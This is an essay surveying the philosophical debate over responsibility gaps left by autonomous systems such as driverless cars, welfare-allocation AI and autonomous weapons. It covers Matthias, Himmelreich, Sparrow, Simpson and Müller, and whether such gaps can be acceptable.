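# Whether responsibility gaps from autonomous systems can be acceptable or desirable

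## What a responsibility gap is and what accepting one means

A responsibility gap occurs when an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a weapon that selects its own targets, causes a harm for which no person is fully responsible, even though a person who did the same thing would be. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about these gaps since 2004, at first mainly about weapons and later about cars, medical diagnosis and the automated processing of welfare claims. Most see a gap as a defect that someone ought to prevent or repair. A minority think some gaps are tolerable, harmless or even worth having. How plausible their view is depends on which kind of responsibility is missing and on how much they claim when they say a gap is acceptable.

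### Matthias's dilemma

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the usual way of deciding who is responsible for what a machine does. An operator who follows the manufacturer's instructions is responsible, because she knows from them what to expect and so has control of the machine. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. In Matthias's example, a man who burns down his house with a candle that was burning normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Both rules assume that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.

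A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory makes the rule hard to apply to either its operator or its maker. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, stores each picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to steer. It falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover made the records that led it there only after it reached Mars. In a second case, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns by experiment that galloping saves its battery, and it gallops into a small child. No one at the factory programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

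Matthias argues that better engineering would not remove the difficulty. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, not as facts or rules that engineers could read and correct, so they can only probe it with test inputs. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error while it is in use, so its designer has to permit errors as part of how it learns. A maker might cite statistics in its defence, for instance that 97 per cent of its lifts run within one per cent of their best performance. Matthias replies that such a figure does not guarantee against the particular failure or establish who is responsible for it.

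Only some of this depends on learning in the field. Even when a network's weights never change after sale, its makers know it mainly through tests, and it can encounter a situation that they never tested. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) trace gaps not only to learning but also to the opacity of AI systems and the number of parties behind them.

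Matthias therefore argues that a society must either give up learning machines or keep them and live with harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He thinks giving them up is unrealistic because traffic control, automated diagnosis and planetary exploration are too complicated for simpler programs that engineers could verify. But he ends by calling for a way to address the gap in moral practice and in legislation, so those who now argue for living with gaps take the second option but reject his conclusion. In a footnote, he concedes that a maker who sold a learning lift without warning of its dangers might be responsible for selling it, though not for the particular breakdown.

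### Himmelreich's definition

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, knew of no definition in the literature that gave necessary and sufficient conditions, and he supplied one for what he called one important kind of gap. On his definition, there is a responsibility gap exactly when three conditions hold together:

1. a merely minimal agent performs some action x;
2. no one is responsible for x; and
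3. a human person who had done x would be responsible for it.

A merely minimal agent can form beliefs, decide and act, in the thin sense in which a driverless car "decides" to stop at a red light, but it cannot be responsible for what it does. Himmelreich's Minimal Agency condition requires that such an agent acted. This excludes floods and landslides, which kill people without anyone being responsible but do not seem morally troubling in the same way. The Responsibility Void condition requires that no one is responsible, and the Lack of Moral Agency condition is the comparison with a human person.

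The definition covers more cases than most people would expect. Animals are also merely minimal agents, as Himmelreich acknowledges in a note, so a dog that bites a stranger despite its owner's every precaution would leave a responsibility gap. He therefore hesitates to call gaps a problem as such, and only assumes they are one for the sake of his argument about weapons. His hesitation is reasonable, because people have long lived with dogs, and anyone who objects to the same kind of gap in a machine needs to explain how the cases differ.

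Responsibility also comes in degrees. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, work with a looser version in which no one else is *fully* responsible. They imagine a government that lets an AI system decide who receives a new welfare payment. Having chosen the system, the government is plausibly partly responsible for what follows, but it is not fully responsible for each wrongful refusal. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, similarly defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility anyone can attribute under the leading theories and how much should be attributed according to robust intuitions. Philosophers dispute whether any real case meets these conditions. Himmelreich himself argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon controls the risk of harm and can be responsible for that risk. Veluwenkamp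 (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers the concept defective and would divide it into two more precise ones.

A further distinction, drawn by Mainz and colleagues, is between being responsible, being fit to be held responsible, and actually being held responsible. Steve throws a rock and breaks a window. He *is responsible* for the broken window because his agency is connected to the outcome in the right way. He is *fit to be held responsible* because it is appropriate to react to him on account of it. He is *held responsible* only when the owner demands a new window. A gap concerns the connection between persons and outcomes, and with it the fitness to be held responsible, rather than whether anyone is actually held responsible. Convicting a helpless safety driver therefore does not close a gap, nor does a gap arise merely because an engineer hides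 his negligence all his life.

### Four gaps in one accident

"Responsibility" can mean several things, and there can be a gap in any of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), a report by fourteen experts for the European Commission, divides responsibility gaps differently. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher, one of the fourteen experts, counts five gaps in the report: accountability, culpability, compensation, obligation and virtue. For the question of acceptance, the two lists reduce to gaps in culpability, answerability, compensation and obligation, and one hypothetical accident can illustrate all four.

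Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger on a wet evening. A woman walks over a marked crossing with a large mirror under her arm. The car does not slow down, and it breaks her leg. The company had run every test the regulator asked for and some of its own, and the car had never failed to stop for someone at a crossing in any of them. Any attentive driver would have seen the woman, so a human who drove on would have been responsible.

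The woman's lawyer first looks for someone to blame. The passenger was reading. The engineers chose a sound design and tested it, and the sensor supplier and the licensing authority did their work properly. If none of them could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the collision, each has a legitimate excuse and there is a *culpability gap*, which means that it would not be fitting to blame or punish anyone.

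She also wants to know why the car did not stop. The company can show her a recording, but no engineer can tell her why the network treated a woman with a mirror as empty road. An *answerability gap* exists when no one can give those affected an explanation and justification of what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide it into gaps in moral and public accountability. On their account, a doctor who cannot explain an AI system's diagnosis to her patient leaves a gap in moral accountability. Public accountability is the special case of officials, who owe an explanation to a forum that can question them and pass judgement. A city would have a public accountability gap if it let a private contractor's software choose which taxis to license and could not explain why those taxis had passed.

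There is a *compensation gap* if no one is bound to pay the victim's hospital bill and lost wages. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not list this gap separately; they treat compensating victims as one of the purposes of attributing culpability. Bonnefon and colleagues address compensation in a separate recommendation, which calls for liability rules that protect victims while respecting companies' desire to innovate. Treating compensation separately is more useful here, because the law can make a company pay for harm without finding that it was careless.

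The *obligation gap* arises earlier. Perhaps no one had the job of finding out how well the cameras worked with reflective objects, because the carmaker and the supplier each left it to the other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a related failure under the heading of active responsibility, in which a manager sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that reducing its bad effects is not her job. They also include people who know their duty but lack the training or the will to carry it out, which is close to what Danaher calls the virtue gap.

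One of these gaps can close while another stays open. If a public fund pays every victim of a driverless car, the woman gets her money but still has no one to blame. The company can also require someone to explain each accident fully and honestly to the injured, even if that person is not at fault. Himmelreich describes a mountain rescue commander who orders an attempt to save an injured climber, when everyone knows that the attempt is risky and that the climber will die without it. The climber and one of the rangers die. The commander must answer for the decision, and may owe an apology, even if he is not to blame. Conversely, if a manager had known about the mirrors and kept quiet, he would be to blame, but a statute that shielded the company and its staff from lawsuits could leave no one bound to pay the woman.

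The gaps also affect one another. If the company plainly should have assigned someone to test for reflections, its managers may be at fault for not doing so, and then there is no culpability gap. A safety officer who has that job and does it well closes the obligation gap, though the car could still hit someone.

### Accidents, many hands and concealment

Matthias describes a second rover, which a technician steers by remote control. Signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the rover is lost in a hole. Nobody is responsible, but Matthias does not count this as a gap because societies already know how to treat such accidents. They blame no one and spread the cost through taxes and insurance.

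Himmelreich's comparison with a human person helps distinguish responsibility gaps from pure accidents. Suppose a child runs out between parked cars so late that no driver could have stopped, and the taxi hits him. A merely minimal agent acted and no one is responsible, but a human driver would not have been responsible either, so this is a pure accident. By the same test, it is doubtful whether Matthias's learning rover leaves a gap, since a human driver who judged the ground by experience and fell into an unseen hole might well have an excuse. The case of the woman with the mirror differs because the machine failed at something people can be expected to do. Anyone who defends gaps by pointing out that societies tolerate accidents still has to show that this kind of failure is sufficiently like an accident.

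Sharing responsibility among many people does not by itself create a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list some of the parties that may be involved in one automated car: a driver, a carmaker, a software firm, a separate machine-learning firm, other drivers whose data trained the system, and agencies for standards, traffic and licensing. If five of these parties were each careless, all five are partly responsible, and the difficulty is working out their shares. But if each acted reasonably and only the combination was dangerous, there is no responsibility to divide among them. Political theorists called this the problem of many hands long before machine learning, and it arises in bureaucracies and corporations even when no computers are involved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes it worse because it involves longer chains of contributors and is opaque.

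Responsibility can also exist but be hidden. A company may know why its car failed but keep the reason to itself, as a trade secret or out of fear of a lawsuit. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* on private contractors who were unable or unwilling to disclose why their systems for allocating welfare benefits in some American states had gone wrong. Inability to explain a failure suggests a real gap in answerability, whereas unwillingness suggests concealment, for which the remedy is an investigation. The two look the same to the injured person, at least at first, so a policy of accepting gaps would have to include a way to tell them apart.

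### What accepting a gap could mean

A society can accept a responsibility gap in advance, by allowing a system into use knowing that no one will be responsible for some of its harms, or afterwards, by declining to hold anyone responsible for such a harm. In either case, "accepting" a gap can mean claims of very different strength. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use one label, deflationism, both for people who would give up some moral responsibility in return for fewer deaths and for people who think a well-regulated gap is no moral problem.

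The strictest view is that no one may knowingly create a gap. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons violate "a fundamental condition of fighting a just war" (quoted by Himmelreich). Such an argument has to establish that having a responsible person is a precondition of acting at all, however many lives would be saved. It also has to explain why people may keep dogs, if doing so can create a gap too. To apply outside war, it needs a reason to think that a taxi company must meet the same condition as an army. Nyholm, Lang and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby defend a more conditional view about medical AI whose workings no one can inspect. They argue that a gap no one addresses creates serious moral problems, but that using such systems is permissible if the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for outcomes for which they are not strictly to blame.

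Others treat a gap as a loss that benefits can outweigh, so they must say what is lost. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe several possible losses from culpability gaps. People who can escape blame have less incentive to take care, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. The public, with no proper target for its resentment, may look for a scapegoat. The defender has to show that the system's benefits exceed these losses, and that the people who bear them don't bear them merely for the convenience of others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to arguments that count only total deaths, because these obscure individual rights and the fair distribution of risk, though they agree that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable. Much of this is a factual question, and the answer can differ between systems.

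A bolder claim is that a responsibility gap makes nothing worse. The woman's broken leg is just as bad, but the lack of a culprit does not add to the harm. One way to test this claim is to imagine her accident twice, with the same injury, explanation, payment and software repairs, but with somebody at fault in only one version. If there is any reason to prefer that version, the claim fails. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report a similar position from Simpson and Müller (2016), who compare AI systems with bridges. Some bridges collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and if a society has kept the risk low and fairly shared, it has no moral problem left to solve. Anyone who makes the bolder claim must show that everything valuable about responsibility either remains despite the gap or was never owed to the victim.

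Finally, a gap might be a positive good. Danaher thinks some gaps are, because machines can relieve people of choices between moral claims that cannot all be met. Mainz and colleagues think so because it is bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing. For a gap to be good in this sense, the good has to come from the gap itself. A driverless car that kills fewer people is valuable for the lives it saves, and would be no less valuable if someone were responsible for the remaining deaths. To separate the value of a gap from the value of better decisions, Mainz and colleagues suppose that human officials and the AI system make roughly the same kinds of error at the same rate. They claim only that there is a pro tanto reason in favour of a gap, which other reasons can outweigh, and they allow that most gaps in real cases of AI decision-making may still be worth avoiding.

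A gap can therefore be good in one respect and impermissible on balance, but it cannot both involve no loss and involve a loss that needs outweighing. The same person may also judge different kinds of gap differently. For example, someone can consistently hold that having no one to blame for the injury to the woman's leg is no loss, that safer streets outweigh the lack of an explanation, and that no company may put a taxi on the road until someone is bound to pay her bills.

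## Whether there are any gaps to accept

Several philosophers think there are no responsibility gaps for a society to accept. Some hold that a harm either traces back to a person who is to blame or is an accident. Others assign responsibility to engineers who did nothing wrong or to the machine itself. The accident with the mirror is a good test of these views, because everyone at the taxi company took care and no one could reasonably have foreseen the failure.

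### Tracing a harm to an earlier choice

A drunk driver who cannot avoid a cyclist is still to blame for hitting her, because he could have decided, while still sober, not to drive. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for following responsibility back from a moment when someone lacked control to an earlier moment when he had it. By the same argument, whoever chose to deploy an autonomous system is responsible for what it later does, even if no one could have stopped it at the time.

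Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, point out that the person to blame for a crash need not be the driver. Someone who sabotages a stranger's car can be to blame when it crashes, and engineers can be to blame for a driverless car's accident if their negligence led to it. The same reasoning applies to people who use a machine to avoid blame. Philip Pettit, who writes about corporate responsibility, worried that gaps would let individuals escape blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that anyone who deliberately sets up an artificial agent to do wrong is to blame for setting it up.

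Tracing requires that the person had control at the earlier moment and knew, or should have known, that the choice was wrong or dangerous. The drunk driver meets both conditions. According to Sparrow, the designers of a learning weapon do not, because its decisions may lead to outcomes "that they could neither control nor predict" (quoted in Oimann and Tollon 2025, *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*). Heather Roff, also writing about autonomous weapons, adds that a programmer would need some degree of knowledge that the wrongful act would occur. The taxi company had no such knowledge about mirrors.

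A defender of tracing can answer that the company did foresee accidents in general, since a company that runs thousands of cars for years can be almost certain that one of them will hurt somebody. Himmelreich's commander is similarly responsible, because he controls the risk even if he does not control the particular harm. But foreseeing or controlling a risk cannot be enough for blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks contrast the drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes. She also chose to drive, and she knew that driving sometimes injures people, yet she is not to blame. The careful taxi company is more like her than like the drunk driver. Its size makes some harm more predictable, which is a good reason to demand more testing from it. But if it has done that testing and the service is worth the remaining risk, it was justified in deploying the cars. The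 company is responsible for deciding to run the risk, but it does not follow that anyone is to blame for the woman's broken leg.

Tracing therefore makes gaps rarer without eliminating them. Investigators should look for a negligent person before anyone concludes that there is a gap, because that person may have worked far from the accident and years before it.

### Harm without blame

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that every supposed gap is either a case of indirect responsibility, like the negligent engineers, or a harm for which no one is to blame. They also argued, informally at first, that the very idea of a gap is incoherent, and their 2024 paper sets that argument out step by step. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, even though no human being can be blamed for it. They then argue as follows:

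1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
2. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it is possible to attribute it, because no one can have a reason to do the impossible.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it, and the two halves of the definition contradict each other.

The contradiction depends on how a responsibility gap is defined. Himmelreich's definition avoids it because his comparison with a human person does not require that blame is fitting in the actual case. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that this is the wrong comparison. They say that a machine that can act but cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child than an adult, and that no one finds it troubling that a young child is not to blame.

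The comparison with children is weaker than it seems. Young children are not given jobs such as driving a taxi, and anyone who gave a child that job would be to blame for the result. Companies are giving machines jobs that only responsible adults used to do, so it is natural to ask what an adult in the same job would have to answer for.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies that responsibility gaps exist. Danaher summarises Tigard's argument as a dilemma, which assumes that machines are not fitting subjects of blame. If responsibility for a harm traces back to human beings, others can hold them responsible, so there is no gap. If it does not, there is no fitting subject of blame, so the demand for a culprit is illegitimate and there is again no gap.

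Tigard's conclusion follows only if responsibility cannot be missing when no one is a fitting target for it. On that premise, there could be no gaps whatever machines did, so the disagreement seems partly verbal. The woman with the mirror still has no one to blame, whereas she would have had someone if a person had been driving. One can agree with Tigard that it would be wrong to invent a culprit for her and still ask whether it matters that she has no one to blame.

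He also gives a reason to keep some practices of accountability when no one deserves to suffer. People often hold others to account because they want them to learn from their mistakes. In *Find the Gap* (2024), Vallor and Vierkant quote this passage with approval and argue that the people behind an autonomous system should become more answerable to those it affects. The taxi company's engineers could learn a lot from the woman's accident even though none of them is to blame.

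### Too many people who must answer

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener holds that the driver is still morally answerable. On this view, a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was careful, when she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability* and distinguishes it from strict liability, under which a person can owe compensation or face punishment however careful she was.

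To support this view, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When someone fails to do what she had a reason to do, the reason persists as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The lorry driver was trying not to hit anyone, and he failed. The next best thing is to face the child's family, explain what happened and assure them that he took care. Dismissing the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would disrespect them. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, but says the argument is not conclusive.

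In one of Kiener's AI examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when its sensors detect a clear road, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has bought fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable for the whole crash, because each helped to cause a single event that cannot be divided into parts. In his view, a person either is answerable for it or is not, although someone who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer. Testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants may be answerable too. He excludes people whose mistakes made no difference, so Carol would not be answerable if she had designed only a faulty backup system that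 was never used.

In practice, there are too many answerable people to question them all, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that some of them could volunteer, which would give others permission to hold them answerable without singling them out unfairly.

David Shoemaker, a leading theorist of responsibility, rejects the starting point because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the lorry driver's accident does not reflect his. But even if Kiener is right that the driver is answerable, the driver may only need to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. An engineer at the taxi company could likewise describe her tests and apologise, even if she could not say why the car did not stop. This would narrow the answerability gap but not close it.

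Kiener's scheme would not narrow the culpability gap. He anticipates this objection and asks what blame would add once a society had a fair and workable way of making people answer. He allows for blame if the answers reveal that someone was at fault. This is close to an argument for accepting culpability gaps, provided the people involved do answer. There is some reason to doubt that they will. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work on AI, describes how companies and others deflect blame through disclaimers, terms of service and design choices that shift accountability to other parties, users or the AI system. It also describes people who build or operate AI systems without knowing that professional ethical guidelines exist. If that is typical, Kiener's scheme will need rules that compel someone to answer.

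### Holding the machine responsible

Christian List proposed in 2021 that some AI systems might themselves bear a form of moral and legal responsibility, as companies and states arguably do. A company's procedures can produce a decision that none of its members directly supports, and many philosophers conclude that the company is an agent in its own right. List thinks it may be plausible to treat some AI systems similarly. He would permit the use of AI systems in high-stakes settings only where the system or its legal representative is fit to be held responsible.

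This depends on whether the system can respond to moral reasons. David Copp makes a parallel argument about organisations. He imagines a case in which every member has an excuse or a justification, yet it seems implausible that no one is to blame, and he infers that the organisation itself must be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that an organisation might respond only to its own interests. If so, no intuition about blame, however strong, could justify calling it a moral agent. Likewise, the injured woman's wish for someone to blame is no evidence that the driverless taxi can understand what it did to her.

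The legal representative is more practical for present systems. An insurer or the taxi company could accept liability in advance, which would meet List's condition. This would close the compensation gap but, like a public fund for victims, leave the culpability gap open.

### An older disagreement about responsibility

Oimann and Tollon think the debate has stalled because its participants disagree about what responsibility is. Before P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, philosophers commonly assumed that a person *is* responsible because she has certain capacities, such as control over what she does, and that this determines whether others may *hold* her responsible. Many readers take the opposite view from Strawson, that holding people responsible, through resentment and similar reactions, determines what it is to be responsible.

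Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by whether they begin with capacities or with human practices. Sparrow and Roff begin with capacities and conclude that there are gaps, because no one has enough control over the machine. Himmelreich also begins with capacities, but he thinks control over the risk is enough. Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh begin with human practices and see no gap, since practices can adapt to new technology. Oimann and Tollon found no one who begins with practices and concludes that there are gaps.

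Seven authors are a small sample, and Danaher is hard to place in it. Oimann and Tollon class him as a sceptic about gaps based on a 2016 paper, though by 2022 he was defending the value of some gaps. Still, their diagnosis explains why the two sides so often fail to address each other's arguments. It also matters for acceptance, because if reactions determine who is responsible, a society that stopped looking for culprits after machine accidents might thereby abolish its gaps. To object, a critic would need a standard for judging whether the society's reactions were fitting.

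Psychological experiments show that people are often willing to blame robots, which is awkward for both sides. Sparrow and Himmelreich would have to explain why these reactions are mistaken. Tigard has a harder task, since on his view reactions are part of what makes someone responsible. A more recent set of experiments, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), found that people still tend to hold developers causally responsible even when they see the AI as the main cause. However, the developers in the scenarios it compares had either ignored safety evaluations for profit or never run them. The result is evidence about how people judge careless developers, but a gap arises only when the developer was careful.

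Veluwenkamp would replace the concept of a responsibility gap instead of choosing a side. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, he proposes two replacements, *epistemic responsibility gaps*, which concern knowledge of responsibility, and *control misalignments*. His earlier paper with Hindriks shows why control might be the better focus. They say that an agent has a *control gap* when its control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should imitate. The remedy is a safer machine or better supervision, and engineers can start work on either without first settling who is to blame.

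### What is left to accept

If investigators can trace a harm to a careless person, there is no gap to accept, and talk of one would only help that person escape blame. If they cannot, the critics prefer to call the case a blameless harm. Whatever the case is called, a society still has to decide whether to allow machines on its roads when it knows they will cause some injuries like that of the woman with the mirror. Mainz and colleagues likewise say that readers who deny that there are gaps can take their argument as one about blameless harm.

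An accident can be blameless even if the risk that led to it was unacceptable. Suppose the taxi company discovers after the accident that its cars regularly fail to detect people carrying large reflective objects. The risk was too high from the beginning, but no one could have known it, so no one is to blame for the woman's injury. This is a counterexample to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's claim that a blameless accident, however tragic, falls within the range of morally acceptable risks.

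Anyone who would accept blameless harms therefore needs a separate standard for how much risk a machine may impose. Simpson and Müller also need one when they compare AI systems with bridges. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that the standard may be stricter for machines than for people, because we might forgive flaws that are part of the human condition but not similar flaws in a machine that could have been built without them.

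## Failures for which no one is to blame

The most detailed standard for how much risk a machine may impose comes from a dispute about weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that armies may not use autonomous weapons, because no one would be responsible for the crimes the weapons committed. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, replied that some failures are nobody's fault, even when the machine is a weapon. They judge a weapon by whether it imposes risk fairly.

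### Sparrow's trilemma

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI system, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The system kills them for a reason, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it mistakes them for anyone else or misreads its orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one when an AI system does it.

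Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. An army that kills people when no one will answer for their deaths treats them like vermin, and their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. In practice, courts also cannot enforce the laws of war if they have no one to prosecute. Sparrow objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties they cause, but he accepts that accidents happen in war and does not demand a culprit for every death.

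The designers of an autonomous weapon are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, Sparrow thinks the responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. The more the weapon learns from its own experience, the less its designers determine its choices, and he compares them to parents whose children have left home.

The commander is a more natural candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that shells can go astray, and she is responsible if they do. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks it would be unfair to punish her for choices she did not control.

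The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. In Sparrow's view, it makes sense to hold something responsible only if others could punish it, and punishment requires real suffering that could move people to sympathy or remorse. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person. Its death would matter as much as a soldier's, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would bring no moral gain.

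Sparrow argues that requiring a human to approve each attack would help only for a while, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam the communication link. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

His argument about the commander is the easiest to resist because, as Himmelreich argues, she still controls the risk. He compares her to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Unlike the killer, the commander may have a good justification for the risk she takes, so we cannot say whether she is to blame without knowing how reliable the weapon had to be.

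### The comparison with child soldiers

Sparrow supports his argument by comparing autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children do not understand enough to be responsible for what they do. He expects that for the foreseeable future autonomous weapons will also act without their commanders' full control and without being responsible for what they do.

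Simpson and Müller agree that the grey area exists. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed a toddler in Britain. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, no one was fully responsible for it. But Simpson and Müller deny that child soldiers leave a gap of this kind. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa, armed them and led them out to kill, and Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for those killings. They would be responsible even if the army had had a legitimate purpose, because it is negligent to give children a task that requires more competence than they have, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. By the same reasoning, those who deploy an incompetent robot are responsible for the people it wrongly kills.

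The comparison works well for incompetent robots but less well for competent ones. A learner who passes her driving test becomes responsible for her own driving. A robot might pass an equivalent test, and deploying it would then not be negligent, but the robot would not become responsible for anything. If it then killed a civilian, the comparison with children would not identify anyone to blame. Simpson and Müller need a separate account of such failures, and they take it from engineering.

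### The tolerance level

An engineer designs a bridge to work under certain conditions. In Simpson and Müller's example, it must stand for a hundred years in temperatures from −20 to 50 degrees, survive earthquakes up to 5.0 on the Richter scale and carry vehicles of up to five tons. They call the required degree of reliability the *tolerance level*. Whoever sets it must weigh the cost of construction against the bridge's value and the expected losses from its failure, and consider who would bear those losses.

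If the bridge collapses, investigators can use the specification to find out who is responsible. It may be a driver who took a seven-ton truck across, or an engineer who put too much sand in the concrete, in which case the official who inspected her work is probably responsible too. But suppose the bridge collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years. Making it strong enough to survive would have used resources that could have done more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller say any deaths are tragic but no one's fault.

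With some products, a single failure reveals very little. Mefloquine, a drug that protects against malaria, makes some people hallucinate. Simpson and Müller suppose that this ought to happen to no more than one patient in 1,000. If Andy takes the drug and hallucinates, examining him will not show whether the drug is good enough. That depends on how many other people took it, how many of them hallucinated and how well it protected them. The same is true of driverless cars. The broken leg of the woman with the mirror does not by itself prove that the taxi was unfit for the road.

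Simpson and Müller also use the drug case to distinguish responsibility from blame. The company sells a product that it knows can cause serious harm, so they hold it responsible for Andy's hallucinations and say that it may owe him compensation. But if the drug is as reliable as it ought to be, the company is not to blame, because no one can be to blame for not doing what she was not required to do. Such a failure leaves a culpability gap but not necessarily a compensation gap.

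This step is hard to dispute, since Simpson and Müller define the tolerance level as the reliability that morality requires. Whether anyone is to blame then depends on how high that level is. If a weapon must never kill a civilian, someone is to blame whenever it does, unless she has an excuse. If the tolerance level allows the weapon to attack, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, no one is to blame for those civilian deaths. Simpson and Müller follow the philosopher Judith Thomson, who held that people may sometimes act against a right, for instance by diverting a runaway trolley from five workers towards one. They therefore do not claim that the victims had no right to live.

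The disagreement with Sparrow is partly about how common such deaths would be. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, calls responsibility gaps clearly undesirable and would rule out any system that produced them frequently. He expects robots to reduce the number of gaps, because a robot can record everything it does, whereas investigators often cannot establish who was responsible for a killing by human soldiers. Rao, in the 2023 student essay *Why the Responsibility Gap is Not a Compelling Objection*, adds that developers are responsible if they fail to test properly for a known kind of fault, such as mistaking civilians for combatants, even if they could not have predicted the particular error.

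"Typically" in Sparrow's principle could refer to the number of deaths for which no one is to blame or to their share of all wrongful deaths. Careful engineers eliminate the failures that would have been somebody's fault, so the better the weapon, the larger the share of its remaining failures that are no one's fault. Counting the deaths makes more sense, because a principle based on their share could rule out an excellent weapon and permit a shoddy one.

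### Imposing risk fairly

An obvious objection to treating weapons like bridges is that drivers choose to use a bridge and benefit from it, whereas civilians in a country under attack have not agreed to face robots. The attacker also seems to be protecting its own soldiers by transferring danger to these civilians. Simpson and Müller compare this to a world, borrowed from *The Wind in the Willows*, in which only Toads have cars and all the other animals walk. They suggest that in such a world someone is to blame every time a car runs over a pedestrian.

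To answer the objection, they adopt the philosopher James Lenman's principle that anyone who imposes a risk on others must take all reasonable precautions and be able to justify what she does to each person in terms of that person's own reasons. They apply it to a population of 20 million people and compare four policies.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
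| None | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F would lead to fewer deaths than policy E, but Simpson and Müller reject it because it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, for the benefit of everyone else. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Policy H would be fairer still. They think it is unavailable for weapons, because robots can remove the danger to an army's own soldiers but not to civilians.

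Whether robots are like policy G depends on what would happen without them. Simpson and Müller compare the risk that robots pose to civilians with the risk that human soldiers would pose, rather than with the risks of ordinary life. In their example, a council builds a dam above a valley where floods often threaten the villagers. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers still benefit if they are now less likely to drown.

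Simpson and Müller conclude that autonomous weapons must pose less risk to civilians than an all-human army would, and that this risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. Neither condition depends on the total number of deaths, so a robot that saved a thousand soldiers but made civilians slightly less safe would fail. They also say that meeting both conditions is not enough to make a weapon permissible, since the weapon might, for example, make governments too willing to go to war.

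The dam is an imperfect comparison because no one chooses a flood, whereas the attacking country chose to fight. If its war is unjust, civilians can object to both robots and human soldiers, though using robots makes the wrong smaller. If the country would not have attacked without robots, the civilians are worse off, because the alternative was peace. The case for a driverless taxi is simpler. A pedestrian who never takes one still benefits if it replaces a more dangerous human driver, but not if it only adds to the traffic.

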